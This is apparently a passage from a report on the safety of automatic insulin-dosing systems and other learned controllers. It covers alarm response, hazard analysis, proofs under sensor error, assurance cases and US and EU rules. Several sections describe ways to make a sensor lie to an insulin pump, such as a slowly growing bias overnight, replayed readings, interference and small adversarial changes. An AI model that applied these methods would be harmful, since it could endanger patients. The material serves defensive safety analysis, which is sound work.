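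People who are awake can also respond slowly, especially if most alarms turn out to be unimportant. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2017 that about one alarm in 200 required action and that the median response time was about 10 minutes. The same group had earlier found that nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more unimportant alarms in the previous two hours. Some of the delay may have been good judgement, because a nurse can sometimes tell from other information that a patient is fine, but 10 minutes would be far too long if a ventilator had stopped.

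Earlier warnings can make up for some of that delay. GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of CGM readings and alerts the user if the line will cross the low-glucose threshold within 15 minutes. Six students with type 1 diabetes used these alerts for two months alongside their normal CGM alarms. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, and every participant improved.

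The study had no comparison group, and the weekly surveys and monthly interviews may have made the students pay more attention to their glucose. Their sensors were also not under attack, and a falsely high CGM reading would have suppressed the new alerts as well as the old ones. The result supports early warnings in ordinary use but does not show that they would work during sensor manipulation.

The students' preferences may be more useful to designers than the average improvement. Venugopalan and colleagues first tried to choose the alert settings automatically. They later let the students set the threshold and how often an alert repeated, and five of the six changed the defaults. The students also said they trusted the alerts more once they understood the straight-line method. Giving users this control can reduce alarm fatigue, but it also lets them make warnings so rare that they arrive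 too late.

One participant lost the alerts on a canoeing trip because the original app needed an internet connection. The researchers moved the alert code into the main GlucOS program, which runs on the phone. This made the trusted part of the system slightly larger, but the alerts no longer depended on a server.

A handover also needs a plan for when nobody responds. GlucOS's manual mode keeps delivering a minimum amount of background insulin while it waits for the user, whereas the recalled Mobi pumps delivered no insulin until the user acted. If GlucOS switched to manual mode because the pump driver or the patient's response to insulin appeared unreliable, only the user can restore automatic dosing. This prevents the software from resuming before anyone has looked into the problem, and the background insulin gives the user several hours to do so.

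## Finding dangerous scenarios and arguing that a system is safe

Limits and fallbacks protect people only from dangers the designers thought of. The infant incubator in the earlier experiment had an alarm for a hot cabin but none for a cold one. Analysts use structured methods to find such gaps before a product goes on sale. The manufacturer then needs evidence that its safeguards work, and an argument for why this evidence shows that the product is safe.

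### Working back from an injury

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm even if none of its parts breaks. Analysts draw the system's control structure, a diagram of which components send commands and which send measurements back. They then choose the losses they want to prevent and trace each one back through the diagram. A security version, STPA-Sec, adds causes that an attacker could create. The table shows one path through an AID system.

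| Step | Result for the insulin loop |
|---|---|
| Loss | The patient is injured or dies |
| Hazard | The insulin on board will take glucose below 70 mg/dL |
| Unsafe control action | The controller orders a correction dose when true glucose is already at or below the target |
| Cause | The CGM reads too high |
| Constraint | The pump must limit automatic insulin over three hours, whatever the CGM reads |

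A full analysis has many such paths. For each command, analysts consider what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. For example, a falsely low reading could stop insulin all night and cause ketoacidosis instead of hypoglycaemia.

Each unsafe command can also have several causes. A glucose reading might be too high because the CGM has a manufacturing defect or because someone forged its messages. In STPA-Sec, analysts also ask who could bring about each cause, and the answer may change the constraint. An alarm that sounds after 20 minutes without a reading can detect a lost signal, but an attacker could keep it silent by replaying old readings, so the receiver must also reject old messages.

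STPA suits connected buildings because their accidents often involve parts that work as designed. In the earlier example, a false temperature reading opened the bedroom window, but the window and both rules worked correctly, so checking them one at a time would reveal no fault. An analyst using STPA would start with the harm, a dangerously cold infant, and look for every command that could cool the room.

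The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend on the diagram. If the analysts don't know that a sleeper's weight can affect a CGM, they will probably miss the false readings this causes.

### SAM and SAMD

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes SAM, which partly automates STPA-Sec for medical devices that use machine learning. The analyst adapts a template of the control structure, and the device's designers complete two questionnaires about the device and the products that can connect to it. The answers provide search terms for a public database of known security flaws. The analyst then selects a hazard and a flaw, and a language model writes the steps an attacker might take.

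Mitra and colleagues built control structures for d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses, and for a program that measures bone density. For d-Nav, they chose hypoglycaemia as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe control action. SAM produced a nine-step scenario in which an attacker alters glucose readings on their way to the dosing model. The scenario is plausible, but they give no accuracy figures for SAM. SAM also generates attacks that the device's existing safeguards may already prevent, so someone has to sort through them.

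*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a later tool that automates more of the work. Its inputs are the control structure, a description of the device, the device's learning method, known attacks on that method and the usual stages of a cyberattack. The tool extracts the names of technologies from the device's documents and retrieves up to ten recent database entries for each. A language model then selects the flaws that could let someone inject false data and writes a five-stage attack scenario for each flaw. The researchers tested SAMD on five FDA-cleared products, including d-Nav and software that examines images of the retina.

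| Task | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the technologies named in the documents | All 30 found | The researchers |
| Select relevant flaws from 165 candidates | 57 selected, of which 36 were relevant | The researchers |
| Reject irrelevant flaws | No mistakes in a random sample of 22 of the 108 rejected | The researchers |
| Write correct attack scenarios | About 32 of 36 correct | Two other language models |

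Hallajiyan and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for the scenarios, but this is the average of five device scores, and one device had only one scenario. Counting each scenario equally gives about 89%. Language models judged whether each scenario's steps were consistent with the device and the flaw, which is weaker evidence than carrying out the attack. The sample of rejected flaws was also small. Even if SAMD had wrongly rejected 12 of the 108, a random sample of 22 would miss all 12 about one time in twenty.

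The perfect score for finding technologies covers only the technologies mentioned in the public documents. None of these documents described how the device responds to electromagnetic interference, so SAMD had no information about an entry point that researchers have used against incubators and heart monitors. A database of security flaws is also unlikely to list a defective sensor batch or a carefully chosen meal.

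SAMD took about three minutes to analyse the retina software, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Mitra and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of reported adverse events with medical devices that use machine learning involved data acquisition, but the original study did not find that false readings cause most of the harm.

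That study analysed 266 reports sent to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. It classified 218 of them, or 82%, as problems with data acquisition. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical failure. Only 15, about 6% of all the reports, involved erroneous data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, with problems such as an X-ray arm that moved unexpectedly.

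The figure also provides little evidence about insulin loops, because only five reports concerned drug-dose calculators and the researchers excluded devices that only supply data to a separate learned program, as some CGMs do. Mistakes in using a device accounted for 7% of events, but 56% of those harmed a patient, compared with 13% of events caused by the device.

Other reviews of FDA reports show how hard it is to identify causes. Of the 429 reports covered in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), 108 were potentially related to machine learning and another 148 contained too little information to tell. A product with many reports may not be dangerous. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a glucose-monitoring system with 275 reports, but many of its recorded malfunctions were attributed to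 user error, such as using an expired test strip.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Field reports do capture real patients and faults that nobody expected, which other kinds of evidence may miss.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection: feeding chosen false readings to the system | Showing how the whole loop responds | Covers only the errors someone chose |
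| Patient simulator | Testing dangerous doses on many virtual patients | Leaves out physiology that the model lacks |
| Hardware test | Revealing how real sensors and pumps behave | Usually covers few devices, in a laboratory |
| Formal verification: a mathematical proof | Covering every input within stated limits | Gives no guarantee outside those limits |
| Field monitoring | Finding problems in everyday use | Reports often arrive after harm and may not identify the cause |

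The best-known patient simulator for insulin is UVA/Padova, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations describe how virtual patients absorb food and insulin. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials when testing insulin-control algorithms. A researcher can run a controller on a virtual patient for weeks, add a bias to the CGM readings and see how low glucose falls, without putting anyone at risk.

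Simulators can also include an attacker. *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems*, by Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy, describes a study of two insulin-control algorithms. The study used a glucose model based on UVA/Padova and simulated someone intercepting commands on their way to the pump. Such work is uncommon. Of 20 papers that Nazzal and colleagues found in a search for artificial pancreas security, only one used formal methods.

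Simulated sensors are usually simpler than real ones. The two infusion pumps tested with infrared light responded differently when their drop sensors were saturated. A simulation that assumed the sensors always counted correctly would not have shown this. Researchers should also test a learned controller in a different simulator from the one used to train it, since the controller may have learned to rely on the first simulator's errors.

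### A proof with a limit on sensor error

A proof can cover more cases than any number of simulations, provided its assumptions hold. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) consider a neural network that steers a model car along a straight road in a crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road, however long it drives, if the wind changes by no more than 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units.

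The proof has two parts. A specialised program checks the network alone, and a theorem prover then shows that any controller that passes this check keeps the car on the road. Let p(k) be the car's distance from the middle of the road at step k, y(k) the sensor's reading and c(k) the network's change to the car's sideways velocity. If the last two readings are within 3.25 units of the middle, the network must satisfy

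$$|c(k) + 2y(k) - y(k-1)| < 1.25$$

Substituting this into the equations for the car's motion cancels the earlier positions and leaves

$$p(k+1) = e(k-1) - 2e(k) + g + \delta$$

where e is the sensor error, g is the change in the wind, and δ is the quantity inside the bars above. The car's distance from the middle is therefore less than

$$0.25 + 2 \times 0.25 + 1 + 1.25 = 3$$

which is where the road ends in this model. The next reading will be within 3.25 units, so the same argument applies to the next step and every step after that.

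An attacker may not keep the sensor error within the limit of 0.25. The theorem is still true if the error exceeds that limit, but it no longer applies to the car. If the error can reach ε, the bound on the car's position becomes 2.25 + 3ε, so an error of 0.5 could put the car 0.75 units past the edge of the road. A constant error b moves the car by b in the opposite direction, just as a constant error in a thermostat shifts the room's temperature. An attacker who switches the error between b and −b at every step can move the car three times as far.

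Similar proofs exist for medical dosing. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. They proved, for a simplified model of the body, that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe limit. At each measured concentration, the network must choose a dose whose peak effect would not push the concentration past the limit. This condition does not allow for measurement error. If the limit is 20 units and the sensor reads 12 when the true concentration is 15, the network may give a dose that adds 8, raising the true concentration to 23.

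*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) models sensor error in an insulin loop as random noise that is independent between readings. Such errors largely cancel out over an hour, but a bias does not. Venugopalan and colleagues' GlucOS proof uses the CGM manufacturer's error limits, which describe a sensor that nobody has manipulated.

Researchers can also use test data to set the limit on errors. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied a simulated aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position on a runway from camera images. They verified that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stayed within a range that covered 99.68% of those on test images. The same controller failed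 when the range covered 99.7%, although other settings passed. The proof covers the worst combination of errors within the range, but the range comes from unaltered images.

### Three thousand clean days

A clinical trial needs no assumed limit on sensor error, because it measures how often the whole system fails. If the probability of failure is p each day and the days are independent, the chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

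$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 patient-days without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one per 1,000 patient-days. That would still allow 100 failures a day among 100,000 users. To lower the bound to one per million patient-days, the trial would need three million patient-days without a failure, or about 8,200 patient-years.

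The days also have to be independent, which they rarely are. Suppose 100 patients each use the system for 30 days, and the main danger is an unusual physiology that makes the controller unsafe for a few people. The 3,000 patient-days then count as only 100 independent cases, so up to 3% of patients could still be at risk. If every sensor came from the same production batch, the trial would provide little evidence about defects in other batches.

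An attacker poses a deeper problem, because the bound applies only to days like those in the trial. The trial estimates an average over naturally occurring conditions, but an attacker can wait for the worst conditions or create them.

Suppose the system always fails if the CGM reads 50 mg/dL too high on a night when the patient has just taken a large dose, and this combination occurs naturally on one day in 100,000. The trial then has a 97% chance of running for 3,000 days without a failure, but an attacker who can bias the CGM can cause one on any night the patient takes a large dose.

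Lin and colleagues found a similar difference between random and worst-case errors when they simulated a rover driving around obstacles. They ran 10,000 simulations with random position errors from each starting point, but missed many dangerous starting points that the worst-case calculation identified. The estimates had settled within the first tenth of the runs, so nothing in the results suggested that more dangers remained.

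Hiring people to attack the system gives more relevant evidence, but the 3/n rule still applies only to attacks like the ones they tried. If 300 attempts fail, the bound on the success rate of such attacks is 1%, but a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first try.

### A short assurance case for an insulin loop

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a manufacturer claims that false CGM readings will not cause hypoglycaemia in adults who use its hybrid AID system and approve their own mealtime doses. The pump has the three-hour cap of 3.2 units from the earlier example, and the patient starts at 110 mg/dL.

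| Claim | Evidence | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts have found the important ways a false reading can cause an overdose | STPA by engineers and clinicians | The control structure leaves out no important influence |
| The system rejects forged and replayed readings | Attempts to forge and replay messages | The sensor measured correctly before it signed the reading |
| The pump delivers at most 3.2 units automatically in three hours | Proof of the code and tests on real pumps | The code on the pump matches the code in the proof |
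| Using the whole cap once leaves glucose at 70 mg/dL or higher | Patient simulations | The patient is not unusually sensitive to insulin that day |
| The detector or the patient stops automatic dosing within three hours | Fault injection and alarm trials | The error is detectable, or the patient is awake and notices it |

The manufacturer needs all five claims to be true. If each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

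The fourth claim fails if exercise raises the effect of one unit of insulin from 50 to 75 mg/dL. The 0.8 units above the patient's normal need would then lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 40, taking it to 50 mg/dL.

The fifth claim is the weakest against an attacker because the attacker could increase the bias slowly while the patient sleeps. The pump could then use up its cap several times in one night. The manufacturer could add a stricter overnight cap, or limit its claim to sensor faults and state that the system does not protect against stealthy manipulation.

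Outsiders can rarely check the argument that a system is safe. Mitra and colleagues examined the public FDA summaries of medical devices that use machine learning and found that over 65% either gave no information about how the manufacturer assessed security risks or described inadequate methods. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had not reported safety assessment results for 71.8% of devices. Some manufacturers may have done these assessments without publishing them.

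### Confirmation bias

Leveson argued in 2011 that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Critics of assurance cases often cite the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had missed serious fire hazards. Leveson recommended that engineers try to show how a system could be unsafe, which is how STPA begins.

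Defenders such as John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield reply that bias can affect any safety assessment, and that a written argument at least lets readers challenge its premises. They recommend recording possible objections, which they call defeaters, and answering each one before accepting the claim. The table's column of weakest premises is a simple version of this.

The two positions are compatible, since engineers can use STPA to find dangerous scenarios and an assurance case to explain how they dealt with each one. However, a list of objections is of little use if the people who write it include only those they can easily answer. Independent reviewers who gain nothing from approval are a better safeguard. For the insulin loop, the manufacturer could give them a test pump, a CGM and a patient simulator, and ask them to cause an overdose without setting off an alarm. If they succeeded, the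 manufacturer would have to change the design or narrow its claim, even after 3,000 days without incident.

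## What regulators and standards require

Few rules for automatic controllers require outside reviewers to try to cause an overdose, although such a test can expose weaknesses that the manufacturer has missed. Manufacturers must obey laws, while guidance describes a regulator's preferred way of complying and standards are voluntary. Most of these texts cover accidental false readings in some detail but deliberate manipulation less thoroughly. Specific requirements for learned behaviour are mostly recent or still in preparation.

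### Binding rules for insulin systems in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Glucose sensors and dosing controllers designed to work with other companies' products are in Class II, the middle class. A manufacturer can usually sell a Class II device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The device must also meet "special controls", binding conditions for that type of device.

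The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets out the conditions for sensors. The manufacturer must compare the sensor with laboratory blood tests in a clinical study. The table gives the main accuracy limits for adults, each of which must hold with 95% confidence.

| Sensor reading | Readings close to the blood value | Readings not far from the blood value |
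|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

In the earlier overdose example, the CGM read 170 mg/dL when true glucose was 120, an error of

$$\frac{170-120}{120} \approx 42\%$$

Fewer than 1% of readings between 70 and 180 may be that far off. This limit applies to all the readings in the study together, so in principle almost one sensor in a hundred could be that far off all the time. If the errors were spread evenly, each sensor would make fewer than three in its 288 daily readings, too few to cause much harm. Another special control requires manufacturing checks before release, which should catch defective batches like the one behind the FreeStyle Libre 3 recall.

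The accuracy study measures errors that occur naturally, so a sensor can pass it and still be easy to deceive. The manufacturer must also have a detailed strategy for secure data transmission, but the regulation does not specify the strategy's contents or require anyone to try to defeat it.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the conditions for dosing controllers. The manufacturer must provide clinical data and show that treatment stays safe if the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller must verify the identity of connected devices and record commands, malfunctions and alarms. Normally, it may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor rule.

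The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. This requirement would apply to a reading of 900 mg/dL but not to a false reading of 170, which is an ordinary value. The regulation does not mention machine learning. When the FDA authorised the first such controller in 2019, it warned that lost communication or a security weakness could still cause incorrect dosing, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*.

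### The FDA's closed-loop guidance

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers a wider range of devices, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It is not binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider sensor noise, drift, delay and lost signals. It warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough for a closed loop. It also recommends checking recalls and incident reports for any existing device built into the loop. The recommended limits on treatment include a limit on the total amount delivered, counting any that the body has not yet responded to (called "insulin on board" in the case of insulin).

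The guidance also describes how a closed loop can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally, for example, a controller may keep their blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the blood pressure alarm doesn't sound. The FDA therefore recommends showing users the current and past doses, and warning them when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected. The same display could help users notice a biased sensor, because the dose history may look unusual even though the reading settles at the target.

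The guidance lists cybersecurity threats as hazards, but its examples of disturbances for testing are mostly accidental, such as sensor noise, signal dropout and a change in another treatment. It recommends testing "foreseeable worst-case conditions". These could include a sensor bias that someone slowly increases while the patient sleeps, but the manufacturer decides whether such an attack is foreseeable.

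For learned controllers, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the data represent the intended patients. It gives no other specific advice on machine learning, but suggests that manufacturers discuss their test plans with the agency. A manufacturer could follow this advice without measuring how the model responds to false readings.

### Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices

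*From Vulnerability to Violation* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) explains that Section 524B of the main US law on medical products made cybersecurity a specific legal duty for connected medical devices. Congress enacted the section in December 2022. It requires manufacturers to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and to list the device's software components. MedDeviceGuide, a trade publication, notes that failure to comply is a prohibited act under the law.

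The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, contains the agency's recommendations for meeting this duty. It replaced a version from June 2025. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the revisions included changes to match new quality-management rules, so the new version is not necessarily stricter.

The guidance recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. It also recommends that manufacturers state how independent the testers were. Penetration testing is well suited to checking whether a device accepts forged or replayed messages, but it may miss interference with a sensor's analogue circuit unless the manufacturer includes that in the threat model.

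### Changing models and generative AI

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval for a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each change, how it will test the result and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

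A plan for a learned insulin controller might allow retraining on new patient data if the new version passes a fixed set of simulations. If the simulated sensors are always accurate, a model that had learned from false readings could pass. The plan would need tests with false readings and a way to restore the previous version.

The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise its January 2025 draft on managing these devices throughout their life. The draft is more relevant to sensor manipulation than the closed-loop guidance because it lists data poisoning and inputs altered to deceive a model as threats.

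In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it rates risk on two scales, one running from providing information to acting autonomously and the other measuring the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A generative model that dosed insulin by itself would rank high on both.

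The framework does not yet say what evidence such a device would need, and Covington points out that it does not match the risk ratings to the FDA's three device classes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA paper poses 26 questions, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that it proposes no policy change. The FDA paper is about generative AI, which excludes some learned controllers, such as a small network that outputs only an insulin dose.

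The FDA scheduled a workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on medical robots that act autonomously or under remote control. The announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop as a forum for exchanging views on benefits and risks. A workshop cannot create requirements. According to the announcement, federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" under an executive order, so a search of the FDA's website needs both terms.

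### European Union law

In the European Union (EU), different laws apply to an insulin controller and a factory robot.

| Law | Main duties apply from | Insulin controller | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021 | Covered | Not covered |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Medical law takes priority | Covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Excluded | Covered if it can connect to a device or network |
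| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | Covered if it contains AI | Depends on how the amended act treats machinery |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in Class III, its highest-risk class. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The regulation requires protection "as far as possible" against unauthorised access that could stop a device working as intended. Niu and Lam summarise this more strictly, as a requirement that devices must not fail because of security attacks. They also find the EU's official guidance on this duty less detailed than the FDA's.

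The AI Act deals most directly with learned behaviour. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults and suitably protected against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs. This requirement fits an insulin algorithm that treats its own overdoses as evidence of the patient's needs. The article sets no numerical limits, and the act does not cover an ordinary PID controller with rules written entirely by people.

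These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them by a year (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). For AI in certain sensitive uses, including safety components in heating and water supply, they moved the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices through medical device law instead of applying the AI Act's requirements directly. Legislators debated a similar approach for machinery in 2026, so a robot manufacturer needs to check the amended AI Act to find out which law contains its AI requirements.

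The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, so machine safety law now covers security. Machines that learn and change their own behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record data about safety decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep those data for a year.

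The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most products that contain software and can connect to other devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses within 24 hours of learning about them. The act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, but it will apply common security requirements to much of the connected home, including smart thermostats and locks. It does not require anyone to check whether two secure products could together create a dangerous chain of actions.

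### Standards for factories

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protection system that rarely has to act, SIL 2 allows a failure probability of 0.1% to 1% each time it is needed, and SIL 3 allows 0.01% to 0.1%.

The earlier protection system with three sensors illustrates the calculation. Each sensor missed a real hazard with probability p = 1%, and two had to signal before the system stopped the process. If a fraction β of failures has a cause that affects all three, the probability of missing the hazard is approximately

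$$3p^2 + \beta p$$

This comes to 0.08% with β at 5%, which is within the SIL 3 range, and 0.13% with β at 10%, which meets only SIL 2. A real assessment would also include the logic and the valves. The calculation does not cover an attacker who controls two of the sensors, but IEC 61508 includes malicious actions in its hazard analysis and refers engineers to separate security standards.

The IEC 62443 series covers security for industrial control systems. Engineers divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and choose a security level for each. The levels range from 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The series requires components to check their inputs and to move their outputs to a planned state if they cannot operate normally. Like the FDA's rule on out-of-bounds data, the input check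 does not cover false readings that are plausible.

Neither series was written for learned control. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice covers only fault correction, though some engineers interpret it as excluding neural networks from all safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how designers might use AI in or around safety functions. It is a technical report without requirements, which a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply.

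In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to consider whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep people responsible for oversight, plan for its failure and avoid relying on language models for safety decisions. The advice is not binding, and it does not define acceptable performance for a learned controller that receives a false sensor reading.

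### One insulin controller

The FDA (2025) cleared the latest version of Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin-dosing algorithm on 3 December 2025, about six months after receiving the application. A company that wants to sell a neural network that doses insulin from continuous glucose monitor readings in the United States might wait longer, because the FDA could decide that the network raises new safety questions and require a different application.

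After 20 minutes without CGM data, the Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin, according to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA clearances. Suppose the new controller has the same fallback and someone uses interference to make the CGM read 50 mg/dL too high.

- The sensor is an approved model that passed its accuracy study.
- The controller verifies the sensor's identity, and the message is genuine.
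- The reading of 170 mg/dL is within the specified bounds.
- The fallback does not start, because no data are missing.

The controller could meet all of these conditions while the patient's glucose fell towards 60 mg/dL. Electromagnetic interference tests might reveal the weakness, but the standard ones use fixed levels of interference rather than a signal tuned to one sensor. The special controls do not require the company to report how low glucose would fall if a plausible false reading lasted all night.

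Limits on dose size would help, but Niu and Lam describe research on attacks that are tailored to one patient and stay within a pump's general safety limits. They also report that in Chang and colleagues' tests of a learned insulin controller, changes of only about 1 mg/dL in the readings could cause severe harm over time. Even a sensor that easily met the FDA's accuracy limits would have larger errors. However, the attacker needed the network's weights, or good estimates of them, to choose harmful changes, and ordinary sensor errors are unlikely to follow the same pattern.

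In the EU, a notified body would assess the controller as a Class III device. If Article 15 of the AI Act applies to medical devices in its present form in 2028, it would give assessors a clearer reason to ask for tests with deceptive inputs. Until then, the company could argue that its general risk assessment was enough.

### One factory robot

Suppose a factory in the EU installs a robot that uses cameras and a neural network to detect people. As in the earlier example, the robot must start to slow down when someone is 1.09 metres away. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements and much of the earlier specification on robots working beside people.

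Safety standards express the reliability of a function in constant use as a rate of dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 2, the rate must be below one per million hours. A thousand robots running all year would therefore have fewer than

$$1{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times 10^{-6} \approx 9$$

dangerous failures. This is a meaningful limit for worn-out parts. It is much harder to calculate for a network that fails to recognise a person in unusual clothing, and it does not predict how often someone will deliberately deceive the cameras.

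From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will cover deliberate interference, but the manufacturer must first decide which attacks are reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer might include a hacked network connection and leave out a bright light aimed at a camera. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would add duties to fix software vulnerabilities, though a software update may not help a camera that correctly records misleading light.

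The regulation requires third-party assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description, but it is less clear whether one that stops learning before sale does. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may be able to assess the robot without a third party, even though the network could still fail to recognise someone.

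US federal law has no safety standard specifically for industrial robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and voluntary robot standards help show what that duty involves. Even without a new law, a factory owner could use the purchase contract to require evidence that a robot has been tested with false distance readings.

### Burden and independent testing

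Device companies argue that extra requirements can delay useful products and consume resources without making patients safer. In late 2026 industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on surgical robots and to align the draft with its other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Delays can affect patients' health. If a new insulin controller keeps blood glucose in the healthy range for two more hours a day, each month of extra review makes patients wait another month for that benefit. Slow approval can also discourage manufacturers from fixing small problems.

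Companies sometimes want more detail from regulators. When the FDA consulted on its closed-loop guidance in 2022, some companies asked for more examples of sensor risks (Eglovitch, 2022, *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices*). The final version included more examples of risks and devices (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*). A specific test can be less of a burden than a vague duty because the company knows when it has done enough.

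Critics are more concerned about who does the testing. Niu and Lam say that in both the United States and the EU, manufacturers choose how thoroughly to model threats, subject to review by regulators. They cite a criticism that current guidelines have no formal way for independent assessors to establish that a product can resist or recover from an attack. User manuals also leave much of the monitoring to patients, which is unrealistic when they are asleep.

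The Diabetes Technology Society, a nonprofit organisation, developed DTSec, a voluntary security standard for connected diabetes devices with independent assessment of compliance. For factory safety, IEC 61508 requires safety assessors to be more independent as the possible consequences become more serious, from a separate person to a separate organisation.

Independent testing has limits too. Testers may know less about the design than the manufacturer does, and a company that pays for its own assessment may choose a lenient tester. A software update can make the result out of date, but requiring a complete new assessment after every update could delay urgent security fixes.

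The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product is sold if it is monitored more closely afterwards. That approach might suit software that drafts a report for a doctor to check, but it suits automatic insulin delivery less well. An overdose can kill before anyone analyses the monitoring data, and monitoring may never reveal a rare attack.

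A narrower requirement would answer much of the objection about burden. Independent testers could feed the finished controller a published set of biased, frozen and replayed readings, plus some the manufacturer had not seen, and measure how low the patient's glucose falls or how close the robot comes to a person. Much of this testing could run automatically after each update. It would check how the controller responds to manipulated readings, which the present rules largely leave to the manufacturer's judgement, though it would not prove the product secure against every attacker.
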